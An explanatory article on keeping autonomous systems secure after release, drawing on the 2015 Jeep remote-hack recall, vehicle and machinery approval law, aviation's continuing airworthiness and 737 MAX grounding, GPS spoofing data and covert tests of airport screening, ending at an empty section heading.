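# Continuous security verification of deployed autonomous systems after release

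## What does an approval at release cover, and why does it age?

Continuous security verification means checking, for as long as a product is in use, that it still resists attack and that nobody has tampered with it. It matters most for autonomous systems, meaning vehicles, robots and software agents that choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. An authority usually examines such a system once, before sale, or leaves that to the maker, and many systems get no outside examination at all. After that, the maker keeps changing the software, owners connect the product to things its designers never tested, and attackers get better. Proposals to keep checking draw on monitoring, repeated testing, control of updates, fresh approval decisions and the power to take a system out of service. Many borrow from aviation, where inspections continue for as long as an aircraft flies,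 and from airports, where officers screen passengers on every trip.

### The Jeep recall of 2015

In an early, well-documented case from July 2015, two security researchers took remote control of an ordinary, human-driven Jeep Cherokee on a highway in Missouri. They turned on the air conditioning, blasted the radio and shut off the engine, according to DW's *Jeep hack sparks recall* (2015). The car was lawfully on sale. Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Matthews's *Jeep Hack* (2015) cites a press report that the company did so under government pressure.

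FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, told regulators that an outside firm had found the vulnerability in January 2014, during a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). The supplier started on improvements at once, and new cars had the main ones from July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait for them until July 2015, eighteen months after the test.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, asked for a formal safety recall on 21 July 2015, the day a magazine published the demonstration. FCA US agreed two days later, while maintaining that the vulnerability was not a "defect" under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act. But in *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners, the company wrote that it had decided a safety defect existed.

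Sprint, the mobile network operator, blocked the long-range route into the cars across the country, which required nothing from owners. The lasting repair was a software update for the radio, which owners could download, have a dealer install in about half an hour, or wait to receive by post on a USB drive. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how long it took to update the recalled vehicles. In its first report, in October 2015, FCA US counted 537,305 vehicles as dealt with, or 38% of those recalled. In the next, it counted 967,732. By July 2017 the figure was 1,397,612 out of 1,416,832, which is very good for a recall, but about 19,000 vehicles had still not been dealt with.

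NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2016. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2016), lists 30 complaints of theft or odd behaviour that owners blamed on hacking, 26 of which arrived after the magazine article. Investigators confirmed none of the 30 and judged that the remedies appeared to have worked. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a driver whose air conditioning misbehaves cannot tell a fault from an attack, which makes owners' complaints a poor way to detect intrusions.

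### Safety, security and the words for checking them

FCA US emphasized that many of the cars had been on the road for up to three years without one known intrusion. Such a record is good evidence about safety, which concerns harm from failures and mistakes. Brakes, for example, wear out at a fairly steady rate, and a large fleet provides enough data to estimate it. The record is much weaker evidence about security, which concerns intentional harm, because the chance of an attack can jump from almost nothing to high on the day somebody works out how to do it.

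Security verification is checking, with evidence, that a system resists attacks and that nobody has altered it. Certification is a formal decision by an authorized body that a system meets stated requirements. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) insist that this body be independent and describe its assessment as legal rather than scientific. A certificate can therefore be legally valid for a car that an attacker can switch off remotely.

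In-service monitoring means collecting and assessing data on how a system behaves after release. It produces evidence but does not include a decision on permission to operate. In recertification, the authority makes a new formal decision after a set time, a change or an incident, and may restrict or withdraw that permission.

The Jeep was not an autonomous system. Fisher and colleagues reserve the term for systems that make their own decisions and act on them without human supervision, though they admit that the boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path while a remote operator sets the destination. But the same problem can arise in autonomous systems, and it is worse there. A driver who loses the engine can at least try to steer for the shoulder, while an empty delivery vehicle has nobody on board to notice that anything is wrong.

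### Who approves what

What an approval covers for cars varies by continent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires an authority to certify that each type of vehicle meets the requirements, a process called type approval. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, confirming that the car matches the approved type and complies with the rules applicable "at the time of its production". Because the approval covers the design and the certificate covers the car when it was made, neither is evidence about the car in its fifth year. VDA, the German car industry's association, describes the procedure before the 2018 reform as mainly the testing of prototypes. The reform also requires member states to make regular spot checks on vehicles already approved, and UN vehicle regulations add duties that continue after sale.

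Under the US system of self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the federal standards and sells it without approval from NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency selects vehicles at random each year, buys them from dealers and has contractors test them, a programme that dates from 1968. These are new vehicles, so even this later check covers the car only as it left the factory. The same document, revised in March 2013, lists the standards then in force, which range from brake hoses to door locks and theft protection. None of them concerns software or network security, so Fiat Chrysler's certification of the Jeep did not cover the security failure that followed.

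The arrangement fits novel designs even less well. NHTSA (2020) took the position that manufacturers need not design vehicles to work with the agency's test procedures, although they must still certify compliance. For automated driving systems, the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists EU rules for three uses of fully automated vehicles and for automated lane keeping. It lists no binding federal standard for the United States, only a January 2025 proposal for a voluntary framework.

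Aircraft face the strictest approval requirements. They are certified by government agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in Europe. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the central requirement is a quantitative demonstration of reliability over the whole operational domain, meaning all the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

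Robots sold in Europe come under machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive, excludes most aircraft products and road vehicles that have their own approval regime. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" among the regulation's new elements. Makers may still assess most products themselves, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), and they affix the CE mark to indicate that a machine conforms. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated tools, and safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour.

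Developers usually release software agents without any approval, once they decide the agent is ready. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties depend on the use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes most AI systems as posing limited to no risk. An agent that sorts job applications is high-risk, but one that books travel ordinarily would not be. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, mostly delayed the high-risk duties. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. According to Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into machinery law.

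### How an approval loses its force

Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, call current vehicle certification static. An authority certifies the state of the vehicle at a single moment, typically production, based on a finite set of tests chosen beforehand. The certificate can remain formally valid but lose its value when the system, its surroundings, or people's knowledge of the system changes. A check designed to detect one of these changes can miss the others.

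The Jeep is a case of changed knowledge. The radio in a 2014 Cherokee was the same before and after the penetration test, so it would have passed the original tests again, and repeating them would have achieved nothing. A record of which products contain which components helps trace a newly found flaw quickly to the affected units. NHTSA's investigators did this tracing by hand, asking whether the supplier's radios were in other Fiat Chrysler vehicles. The company added 7,810 Jeep Renegades to the recall, and the remaining radios turned out to have no wireless link for an attacker to use.

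A software update changes the system itself, at a known time and by someone's decision, so it is in principle the easiest kind of ageing to check. A tester can compare the new version with the old and repeat the tests that the differences could affect. However, standards often don't address such updates. Kusnirakova and Buhnova searched for documents on automated driving from 2016 to 2022, found 27, and excluded those that were unavailable or irrelevant. Of the rest, only seven dealt with updates to an already certified system. The others left it unclear whether the certificate remains valid after an update.

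The machinery regulation has a related gap. Its definition of a "substantial modification" includes digital changes after sale, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them and they raise a risk that calls for extra guards or similar protection. A manufacturer's planned update falls outside the definition, however much it changes the machine's exposure to attack.

A new connection or a new use mostly changes the system's surroundings. The software may be identical, but people who could not reach it before now can, or people can gain more by reaching it. In a second filing on the recall, FCA US (2015) conceded that it had missed some weaknesses in the radio's security "at initial launch of connected services". A radio with a cellular link and a path to the car's other electronics needs far more protection than one that only plays music. The right check is a fresh analysis of who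 can reach the system and what they could do with it, followed by tests of the new routes. For an aircraft, or anything else whose approval rests on an operational domain, no evidence supports a use outside that domain.

Sensors wear, lenses get scratched, and mounts shift after a knock, but no change log records any of it. Comparing software versions would not reveal these changes either, so somebody has to inspect or calibrate each machine. Because the changes differ from unit to unit, they undermine the logic of type approval, where a sample stands for every vehicle built to the design. They also affect security as well as safety. A robot that catches a forged camera signal by comparing it with a second sensor loses that defence when the second sensor drifts.

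An approval can also age because attackers improve, even if the system stays the same and nobody discovers a new flaw in it. The original testers may have reasonably dismissed a known weakness because exploiting it took a specialist team several months. That weakness becomes serious once exploiting it takes an afternoon, and AI assistance is reducing the effort required. The remedy is to test the unchanged system again with current attack methods, because the original result only covers the attackers of its time.

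### Does learning void the certificate?

Continued learning is the cause of ageing that has worried theorists most. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that safety assurance methods assume the system being certified will never change. A system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so any certificate becomes invalid once the system has learned something. Winfield said this is why aircraft autopilots do not learn, and he thought the problem "hard but not intractable".

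The usual reply is that deployed systems do not learn in service either. Intertek (2025), a testing company, states that the vast majority of machine-learning systems run with fixed parameters after deployment. Engineers can test a fixed model like any other software, then test each new version before it replaces the old one. Certification specialists have largely built on this assumption. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) covers only techniques in which learning ends before the system enters service, and *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of avionics, has a similar restriction.

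The reply works against the narrow claim, because a system with fixed parameters cannot have voided its approval by learning in the field. But both groups of specialists adopted the restriction to make their problem manageable (the white paper calls it "reasonable and pragmatic"), so their work cannot show that systems that keep learning are certifiable. Winfield's first premise also covers every change, whatever its source. A company that retrains its model each month and ships the result deploys twelve different models a year, even though each one is frozen while in use. Version-by-version checking answers Winfield only if somebody actually checks each version and can tell which one a given machine is running. A software agent's behavior can also change while its parameters stay fixed, since the developer may give it new tools or let it accumulate notes from earlier tasks.

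A similar dispute remains unsettled in European law because the machinery regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. Intertek favours a wide reading, which counts networks that learned only during training, so a safety function built on one would need an outside assessor. Intertek sells assurance services to makers of such machines and would benefit from this reading. But a narrow reading that excludes these networks would exempt nearly every product now on sale, which is hard to reconcile with the category being one of six listed as needing outside scrutiny.

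### Four triggers, and one robot

An authority or a maker can start a new check for any of four reasons: one is due on a fixed schedule, somebody has changed the system or its use, an incident has occurred, or a continuous signal from in-service monitoring has crossed a threshold. Incidents should include credible reports of flaws as well as actual attacks. Each reason has a characteristic blind spot, which an imagined example can illustrate.

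No authority type-approves a six-wheeled delivery robot that carries groceries around a European town at walking pace, because the European Union's vehicle regulation covers only motor vehicles designed to exceed 25 km/h. The robot counts as machinery. Suppose that its maker takes the narrow view of self-evolving behaviour, assesses the robot in-house, pays for a penetration test, affixes the CE mark and sells forty robots to a supermarket. The town council permits them to use the pavements. Without further work, the evidence will never be better than it is on launch day.

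In the fifth month the maker sends out an over-the-air update with a new pedestrian-recognition model. This change trigger works well because the maker knows the date and contents of the update. Its engineers repeat the driving tests and, since the new model needs a new software library, the attack tests on that part too. In the ninth month the supermarket arranges for the robots to open the street doors of apartment blocks by radio. A robot is now a more valuable target, because an attacker could use it to get into thirty buildings rather than just steal a bag of groceries. This should also be a change trigger, but nobody tells the maker, since the robot's software is the same and the supermarket sees only a convenience for its customers.

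At the scheduled annual inspection, a technician finds two robots with cameras knocked out of alignment, which no software check would have found. A tester also asks what the robots connect to and learns about the doors. The maker then limits when and where a robot may send the command to open them. By then the doors had been exposed for three months, and it would have been fifteen months if inspections took place every two years.

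In month nineteen, a researcher reports a flaw in the modem, which has not changed since launch. This counts as an incident even though no attacker has used the flaw. The maker checks which robots carry the modem, finds that all forty do, and has a fix ready within a week. Thirty-seven robots install it overnight. The other three are in a storeroom with flat batteries. They will still be vulnerable when somebody charges them, unless the maker bars them from service until they have updated.

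In month twenty-six, continuous monitoring shows one robot stopping abruptly eight or nine times a day, always in the same street. Somebody could be shining a light into the camera to see how the robot reacts, or a shop could have a new mirrored front. The maker withdraws the robot, confirms that it is running the approved software, and sends a person to the street, who finds the mirror. The check has kept the robot out of service for two days and caught no attacker, and the maker has to decide whether to raise the alert threshold. If it does, a patient attacker who causes four stops a day will go unnoticed. Even at the current threshold, monitoring might never detect an attacker who had altered the robot's own reports.

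At the end of the third year, the calendar trigger is due again. The robots have had no accident and no known intrusion, and they still pass every test from launch day. Nothing in them has changed, and nobody knows of a flaw. However, the modem's supplier has announced that it will issue no more security fixes, so any flaw found in the modem later will go unrepaired. The council renews the permission for six months, on condition that the maker replaces the modems.

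## How does aviation keep checking aircraft after certification?

The town council in that example had to decide for itself when to check the robots again and what to demand, but airlines don't have that choice. Aviation law requires recurring checks of the design, each aircraft and the crew, and an authority can ground a whole fleet. This system, called continuing airworthiness, developed to deal with wear, faults and mistakes, and has only recently included security rules.

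### Design, aircraft and crew

An aviation authority issues a type certificate for a design once the maker has shown that it meets the standards. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. In the United States this certificate has no expiry date, but it stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require. Europe also requires a review certificate that lasts one year. To issue it, a reviewer checks the aircraft's records and inspects the aircraft. An approved organisation that has managed the maintenance throughout may extend the certificate twice before another full review is required.

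The FAA, the US aviation authority, approves airlines' maintenance programmes and certifies repair shops, mechanics, dispatchers and pilots. A typical programme has light inspections every few hundred flying hours and a heavy one every several years, in which mechanics open up the structure. These inspections can find physical wear that software checks miss.

Pilots are also checked regularly. Under the standard US rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every twelve months and, midway between checks, either pass another or complete an approved simulator course. European airline pilots take a check every six months. An examiner tests how the crew handles engine failures, fires and faulty instruments, usually in a simulator. A pilot who fails cannot carry passengers until they have retrained and passed. The checks cover only emergencies that someone has thought to include in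 the syllabus.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, divides responsibility for the safety of aircraft in service between countries. Under Annex 8 to its founding convention, the country responsible for a design must send safety information to every country where aircraft of that design are registered. Each of those countries is responsible for the aircraft on its own register. Authorities in Indonesia or Ethiopia therefore learn of an American finding quickly, but they decide how to respond.

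### From a defect report to a binding order

In its review of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA (2020) explains how it handles defects found in service. Manufacturers must report malfunctions and defects that meet regulatory criteria, and airlines and accident investigators supply more information. Specialists first judge how urgent the problem is. Where appropriate, they then estimate the probability and severity of each possible outcome, for the fleet and for a single aircraft. If the risk exceeds the agency's guidelines, they calculate how soon a correction must reduce it. A review board of experts debates the analysis and the proposed remedy, which usually comes from the manufacturer.

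The result can be an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change aircraft already in service. The FAA issues one when an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, so one event can lead to an order covering thousands of aircraft. Normally the agency publishes a draft and invites comments. If the danger is imminent, it sends an emergency directive straight to registered owners and operators, and the order takes effect at once, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* page. AviationPros' *What's an Emergency Airworthiness Directive?* (2024) counts only four emergency directives in 2023. In the most serious cases the FAA can prohibit flight altogether, known as grounding.

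It is illegal to operate an aircraft that does not comply with an airworthiness directive. An airline that misses a directive's deadline must therefore ground the aircraft, whereas Jeep owners could keep driving without the recall repair.

### Security in the airworthiness rules

The standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, jointly publish the main technical guidance on aircraft security, so each document has two numbers. Under DO-326A/ED-202A, from 2014, a manufacturer seeking certification should identify which systems an attacker could reach, assess the possible consequences, and show that the protections are adequate. DO-355A/ED-204A, from 2020, applies once the aircraft is in service and covers the handling of aircraft software, access points to onboard networks, the laptops and other ground equipment that mechanics connect, digital certificates, and the response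 to incidents.

Guidance is not binding until an authority builds it into its rules. EASA, the European authority, added security to its certification standards for large aircraft in 2020 and accepts this family of documents as a way to comply. The FAA proposed a general rule for large aircraft, engines and propellers in August 2024. AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards For Aircraft* describes the proposal as an attempt to standardise the criteria and cut the time and cost of certification. By June 2026 the agency had not sent a final version for White House clearance, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026), and was still issuing special conditions for individual designs.

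Europe has gone further by requiring organisations around the aircraft to run a management system that identifies and deals with information-security risks to aviation safety. The rules, known as Part-IS, consist of two regulations, which began to apply on 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026 (Jones Day, *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, 2026). The earlier date was mainly for design and production organisations and airports. Those that followed in February include airlines, maintenance firms, air traffic services and training schools (Papageorgiou, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*, 2026). The rules also apply to the authorities, including EASA.

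*EASA's New Cyber and Data Risk Rule for Operators in Europe* (Mumford, 2026) stresses that Part-IS is a management-system rule and requires no new avionics. An airline can therefore satisfy an inspector by showing a sound process for finding and handling weaknesses. That is useful evidence about the airline, but much weaker evidence that any particular aircraft would resist an attack.

Authorities can also use ordinary airworthiness directives to order fixes for security vulnerabilities. In January 2025 Canada's authority ordered a correction on certain Bombardier aircraft. The FAA first sent its own directive to owners and operators, then published it as a final rule in February 2026. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) describes the remedy as locking features on network interfaces to keep out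 unauthorised users. Existing rules already covered the problem, because an open network port that endangers an aircraft is an unsafe condition. But more than a year passed between the Canadian order and the FAA's published rule, which is a long delay if attackers also read the notices.

### The 737 MAX: nine days to an order

A well-known recent test of continuing airworthiness began on 29 October 2018, when Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, a model the FAA had certified in March 2017.

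The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor was stuck on a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again five seconds after the pilot corrected the movement and released the trim switch.

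The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and nobody had caught the error. This maintenance failure in one aircraft exposed a design flaw in every aircraft of that model, which is the kind of event defect reporting is meant to catch.

The first response was fast. Indonesian investigators shared data from the flight recorder on 4 November. The FAA assessed the risk the next day and issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. The directive required pilots to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA had some reason to trust pilots to do this, because another crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the stabiliser motor and reached their destination.

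### The estimate of further crashes

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, even with the directive in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life if Boeing never changed the 737 MAX's software. Those crashes would kill over 2,900 people. The figures appear in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

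The estimate of 15 crashes covered 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each without a repair, which nobody was proposing. The decision is better judged by the risk until July, when the fix was expected. Spread evenly, the estimate comes to about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, about 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until the fix would have had roughly a 2% chance of another crash. That is high by airline standards, though low enough that officials could persuade themselves to wait. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA by the time of a December 2019 hearing, defended the decision by saying the agency had trusted its emergency directive.

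For the estimate, the FAA assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly, which was optimistic. By then, two crews were known to have met the fault in service, and one of them had lost the aircraft. Two cases prove little, and the directive should have improved the odds, since Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, rather than the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and had judged the outcome "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. The number of aircraft at risk also kept growing, because Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes.

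The FAA re-examined its certification of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. A February 2019 draft of the review found no violation of the regulations by Boeing. The aircraft would have passed its original checks again because they would have relied on the same assumptions about how pilots would react.

### Grounding and return

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others had grounded the model. That evening the FAA's acting head said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded the model the next day. Refined satellite tracking had shown a flight path similar to Lion Air's, and a part found in the wreckage had shown that the flaps were up, the setting in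 which MCAS could operate.

Accounts of those three days differ. FLYING's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that FAA engineers noticed the similarities and urged immediate grounding, but senior officials overruled them. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, covering the same review by the US transport department's inspector general, says the agency waited for better data rather than overriding its staff. The accounts differ less than they seem to, because waiting for better data meant rejecting a recommendation to ground the aircraft immediately. According to HSToday, the inspector general advised the FAA to document how it makes such decisions.

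The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before grounding it, while other authorities grounded it until they had evidence that it was safe. The FAA's approach can work for an isolated mechanical fault, but it seems much worse after a suspected attack, because the attacker may strike again while investigators are still collecting data.

The grounding lasted 20 months. Under the revised design, MCAS compares readings from two sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per event, and the software limits how far it can move the stabiliser. The FAA made all the compliance findings itself, with more than 40 staff working full time and over 60,000 hours of review and testing. The work also uncovered problems that had not contributed to the crashes, including wiring that broke the separation rules and an unlikely failure in the flight computers.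 In January 2020 the updated software failed to start the flight computers properly on a test aircraft, although earlier simulator tests had not shown the problem.

On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. Each aircraft still needed new software, wiring changes and a test of both angle-of-attack sensors before it could carry passengers, and US airline pilots had to complete special training. The recertification therefore covered the design, the individual aircraft and the crews. Other countries made their own decisions.

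### Certification work done by the manufacturer

The FAA doesn't have the staff to check every detail of every design, so its Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a manufacturer's employees determine on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with regulations. The DOT inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the 737 MAX. However, it also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS flight-control software until after the first crash, and that the programme did not ensure that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA were independent enough.

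A special committee of the transport department nevertheless called delegation an "appropriate and effective tool" that lets the FAA use its own staff where they do most for safety. It also acknowledged concerns about undue pressure on the staff who do the delegated work. Limited resources are a serious argument for delegation. The FAA took back all the findings for the MAX recertification, but it needed experienced people from its other offices to do so and could hardly do the same for every project at once. But the case for delegation depends on the FAA learning what matters, and with MCAS it didn't learn enough in time.

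Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires manufacturers to disclose systems that act on safety-critical functions without a command from the crew. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that the law also extended whistleblower protection to employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. The FAA incorporated requirements from the Act into a new order on in-service data, *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023).

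The reforms have had mixed results. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the fuselage of a Boeing 737-9 in flight over Portland. The FAA grounded 171 of the aircraft within hours and then refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX. The speed is encouraging, though a blown-out panel is easier to interpret than a flight path. Later that year the inspector general's report *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024) found that the FAA could not use its compliance system to determine whether problems might be recurring, and that it had no criteria for deciding when to return delegated authority to Boeing. Two recommendations from the earlier audit are still listed as open.

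### What would carry over to other machines?

Sharing data across a whole fleet would be valuable for any autonomous system. A flight recorder recovered from the sea off Indonesia gave the FAA grounds for a worldwide warning within two days. A report of an attack on a delivery robot in one town could likewise warn every other town, provided someone had a duty to file such reports and someone else had a duty to read them.

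Binding orders would help too. An order to the supermarket would have kept the three robots with flat batteries off the street until they had the security fix. But an authority can only send orders to owners it can find. Registers list aircraft owners, but often only the seller, if anyone, knows who bought a robot or uses a software agent.

The aviation industry also keeps records of the parts and software on each aircraft, a practice called configuration control. Without these records, nobody would know which Bombardier aircraft needed the locks. The practice isn't perfect. Boeing intended every MAX to come standard with a warning for when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display.

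Aviation's slow pace of change is much harder to transfer to autonomous systems. Boeing produced twelve derivatives of the 737 between 1967 and 2017, and an authority that watches only a few types can know each one in depth. The 60,000 hours spent on the MAX's return equal more than thirty years of work for one person. That review was an extreme case because it followed two crashes, and ordinary changes take far less time, but even a hundredth of that effort would be hard to sustain for a product whose maker ships a new model every month. Aviation can also be slow to correct problems. In June 2025 US accident investigators issued an urgent recommendation about engine smoke entering the cockpit or cabin of a 737 MAX after a bird strike, and AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* shows the FAA still under pressure to deal with it.

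Aviation can also rely on trained operators as an interim measure. The November 2018 directive changed pilots' procedures but no hardware or software. It proved inadequate, but it was available within days. A delivery robot has no crew to instruct, so the equivalent would be to restrict where it goes or switch it off.

The most fundamental difference from security is that most aircraft failures are accidental. Risk assessment multiplies probabilities across a fleet, which makes sense when faults arise independently. During certification, Boeing considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by false data from the other, and accepted the risk without a simulator test because it judged the combination extremely improbable. That may be right for two unrelated faults, but the estimate doesn't account for an attacker who can tamper with both sensors or exploit one flaw on every aircraft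 at about the same time.

### Jamming and false satellite signals

Defenders of the comparison can reply that aviation now faces hostile interference every day. Jamming drowns out navigation satellites' signals, and spoofing imitates them so that a receiver calculates a false position. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, barely above the 2024 figure. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) reports that spoofing incidents rose 193% compared with 2023, while jamming incidents rose 67%. The RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), relaying Aviation Week, reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, when an aircraft is low and has little time to recover from an error.

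These numbers show that an industry can keep operating under deliberate interference, but they also show a weakness in relying on people to report what they notice. Slides from an ICAO workshop, *GNSS Vulnerabilities Threats* (2026), compare pilots' reports with interference that a monitoring service detected. In May 2026 the service detected 459 cases of spoofing and 3,505 of jamming, while pilots filed 243 reports. Over six months the reporting rate ranged from 2.6% to 8.1%. The RNT Foundation's article gives an even larger gap, with spoofing perhaps 50 times more frequent than reports suggest. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS and has reason to stress the problem, but the workshop's figures also show that most detected interference goes unreported.

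Much of the interference with satellite navigation spreads from conflict zones and affects any receiver in range, so airlines can map it and plan for it almost as they do for bad weather. They would have no such warning of a flaw that let an intruder into one model of flight computer. Repairing the aircraft, the usual remedy, also fits poorly because it cannot switch off a transmitter on the ground. In July 2026 EASA (2026) issued the fourth revision of a 2022 safety bulletin on the subject, citing the growing severity and sophistication of the interference. The bulletin is advice to authorities, airlines and manufacturers, and nobody has to ground an aircraft for ignoring it.

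## What does airport security screening show about repeated checks?

Passenger screening, unlike the airworthiness system, has dealt with deliberate attackers from the start. An airworthiness certificate stands until it expires or an authority withdraws it, whereas airport checkpoint officers make a new decision about every passenger on every trip, even someone who has flown harmlessly a hundred times. The equivalent for a delivery robot would be a check each morning before it leaves the depot, however well it behaved the day before.

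Hardly anyone has developed the comparison with airport screening for autonomous vehicles or AI. The nearest proposal, *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), recommends "the iterative revision of permissible (use, context) pairs for a system". An authority would allow a machine certain uses in certain settings, then extend or shorten the list as evidence came in. The paper cites drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration as an "existence proof" that the method can work. But this method revises a system's permissions and doesn't involve examining each machine before each trip. Anyone who wants screening for robots has to argue from how well it has worked at airports.

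### Sixty-seven failures in seventy tests

The best-known evidence comes from covert tests, in which inspectors pose as passengers and try to carry a mock threat past the officers. The Department of Homeland Security ran such tests on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), its agency that screens passengers at US airports. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that the testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. TSA's acting head lost the job, according to Schneier (2015) in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*.

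Seventy attempts is a small sample, but if they were typical of what the testers could do, the true detection rate was probably between 1% and 12%. According to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, the department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the testers had no specialised background or training. Roth also said that after 115 audits in eleven years, tests of certain systems had found no improvement, despite billions spent on technology.

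The department then opened a training academy for screeners and changed TSA's procedures. Inspectors tested the checkpoints again in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source familiar with the classified report who, when asked whether the failure rate was 80%, answered "You are in the ballpark". If the rate was about 80%, officers had gone from catching about one attempt in 23 to about one in five. But the findings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests were equally difficult both times.

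TSA also ran its own covert tests, using local testers. Zenko describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. When outside contractors took over the tests at forty airports, screeners did worse, and TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom screeners would not recognise. At one small airport, the screeners would have recognised most of the available staff.

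GAO also found that TSA headquarters neither required local directors to act on the recommendations from these tests nor tracked whether they did. In the public version of a classified report, GAO (2019) said that TSA had since taken steps to strengthen its testing. But in testimony that June, GAO (2019) said that TSA's new process for dealing with the weaknesses it found had not yet resolved any of them.

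The inspector general's final report on the latest known round of tests, issued on 1 November 2025, questioned whether scanners could detect threats in footwear now that passengers may keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as top secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. The law gives an agency 90 days to say whether it agrees with such a report and what it will do. By March 2026 the inspector general had received no answer, though the former homeland security secretary had testified that TSA had already carried out every recommendation.

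Repeated checks of airport screening succeeded in finding weaknesses, but checkpoints stay open even when those weaknesses are unresolved. An airline that ignores an airworthiness directive, by contrast, has to stop flying the aircraft. This difference probably matters more than the headline failure rates.

### What the tests leave out

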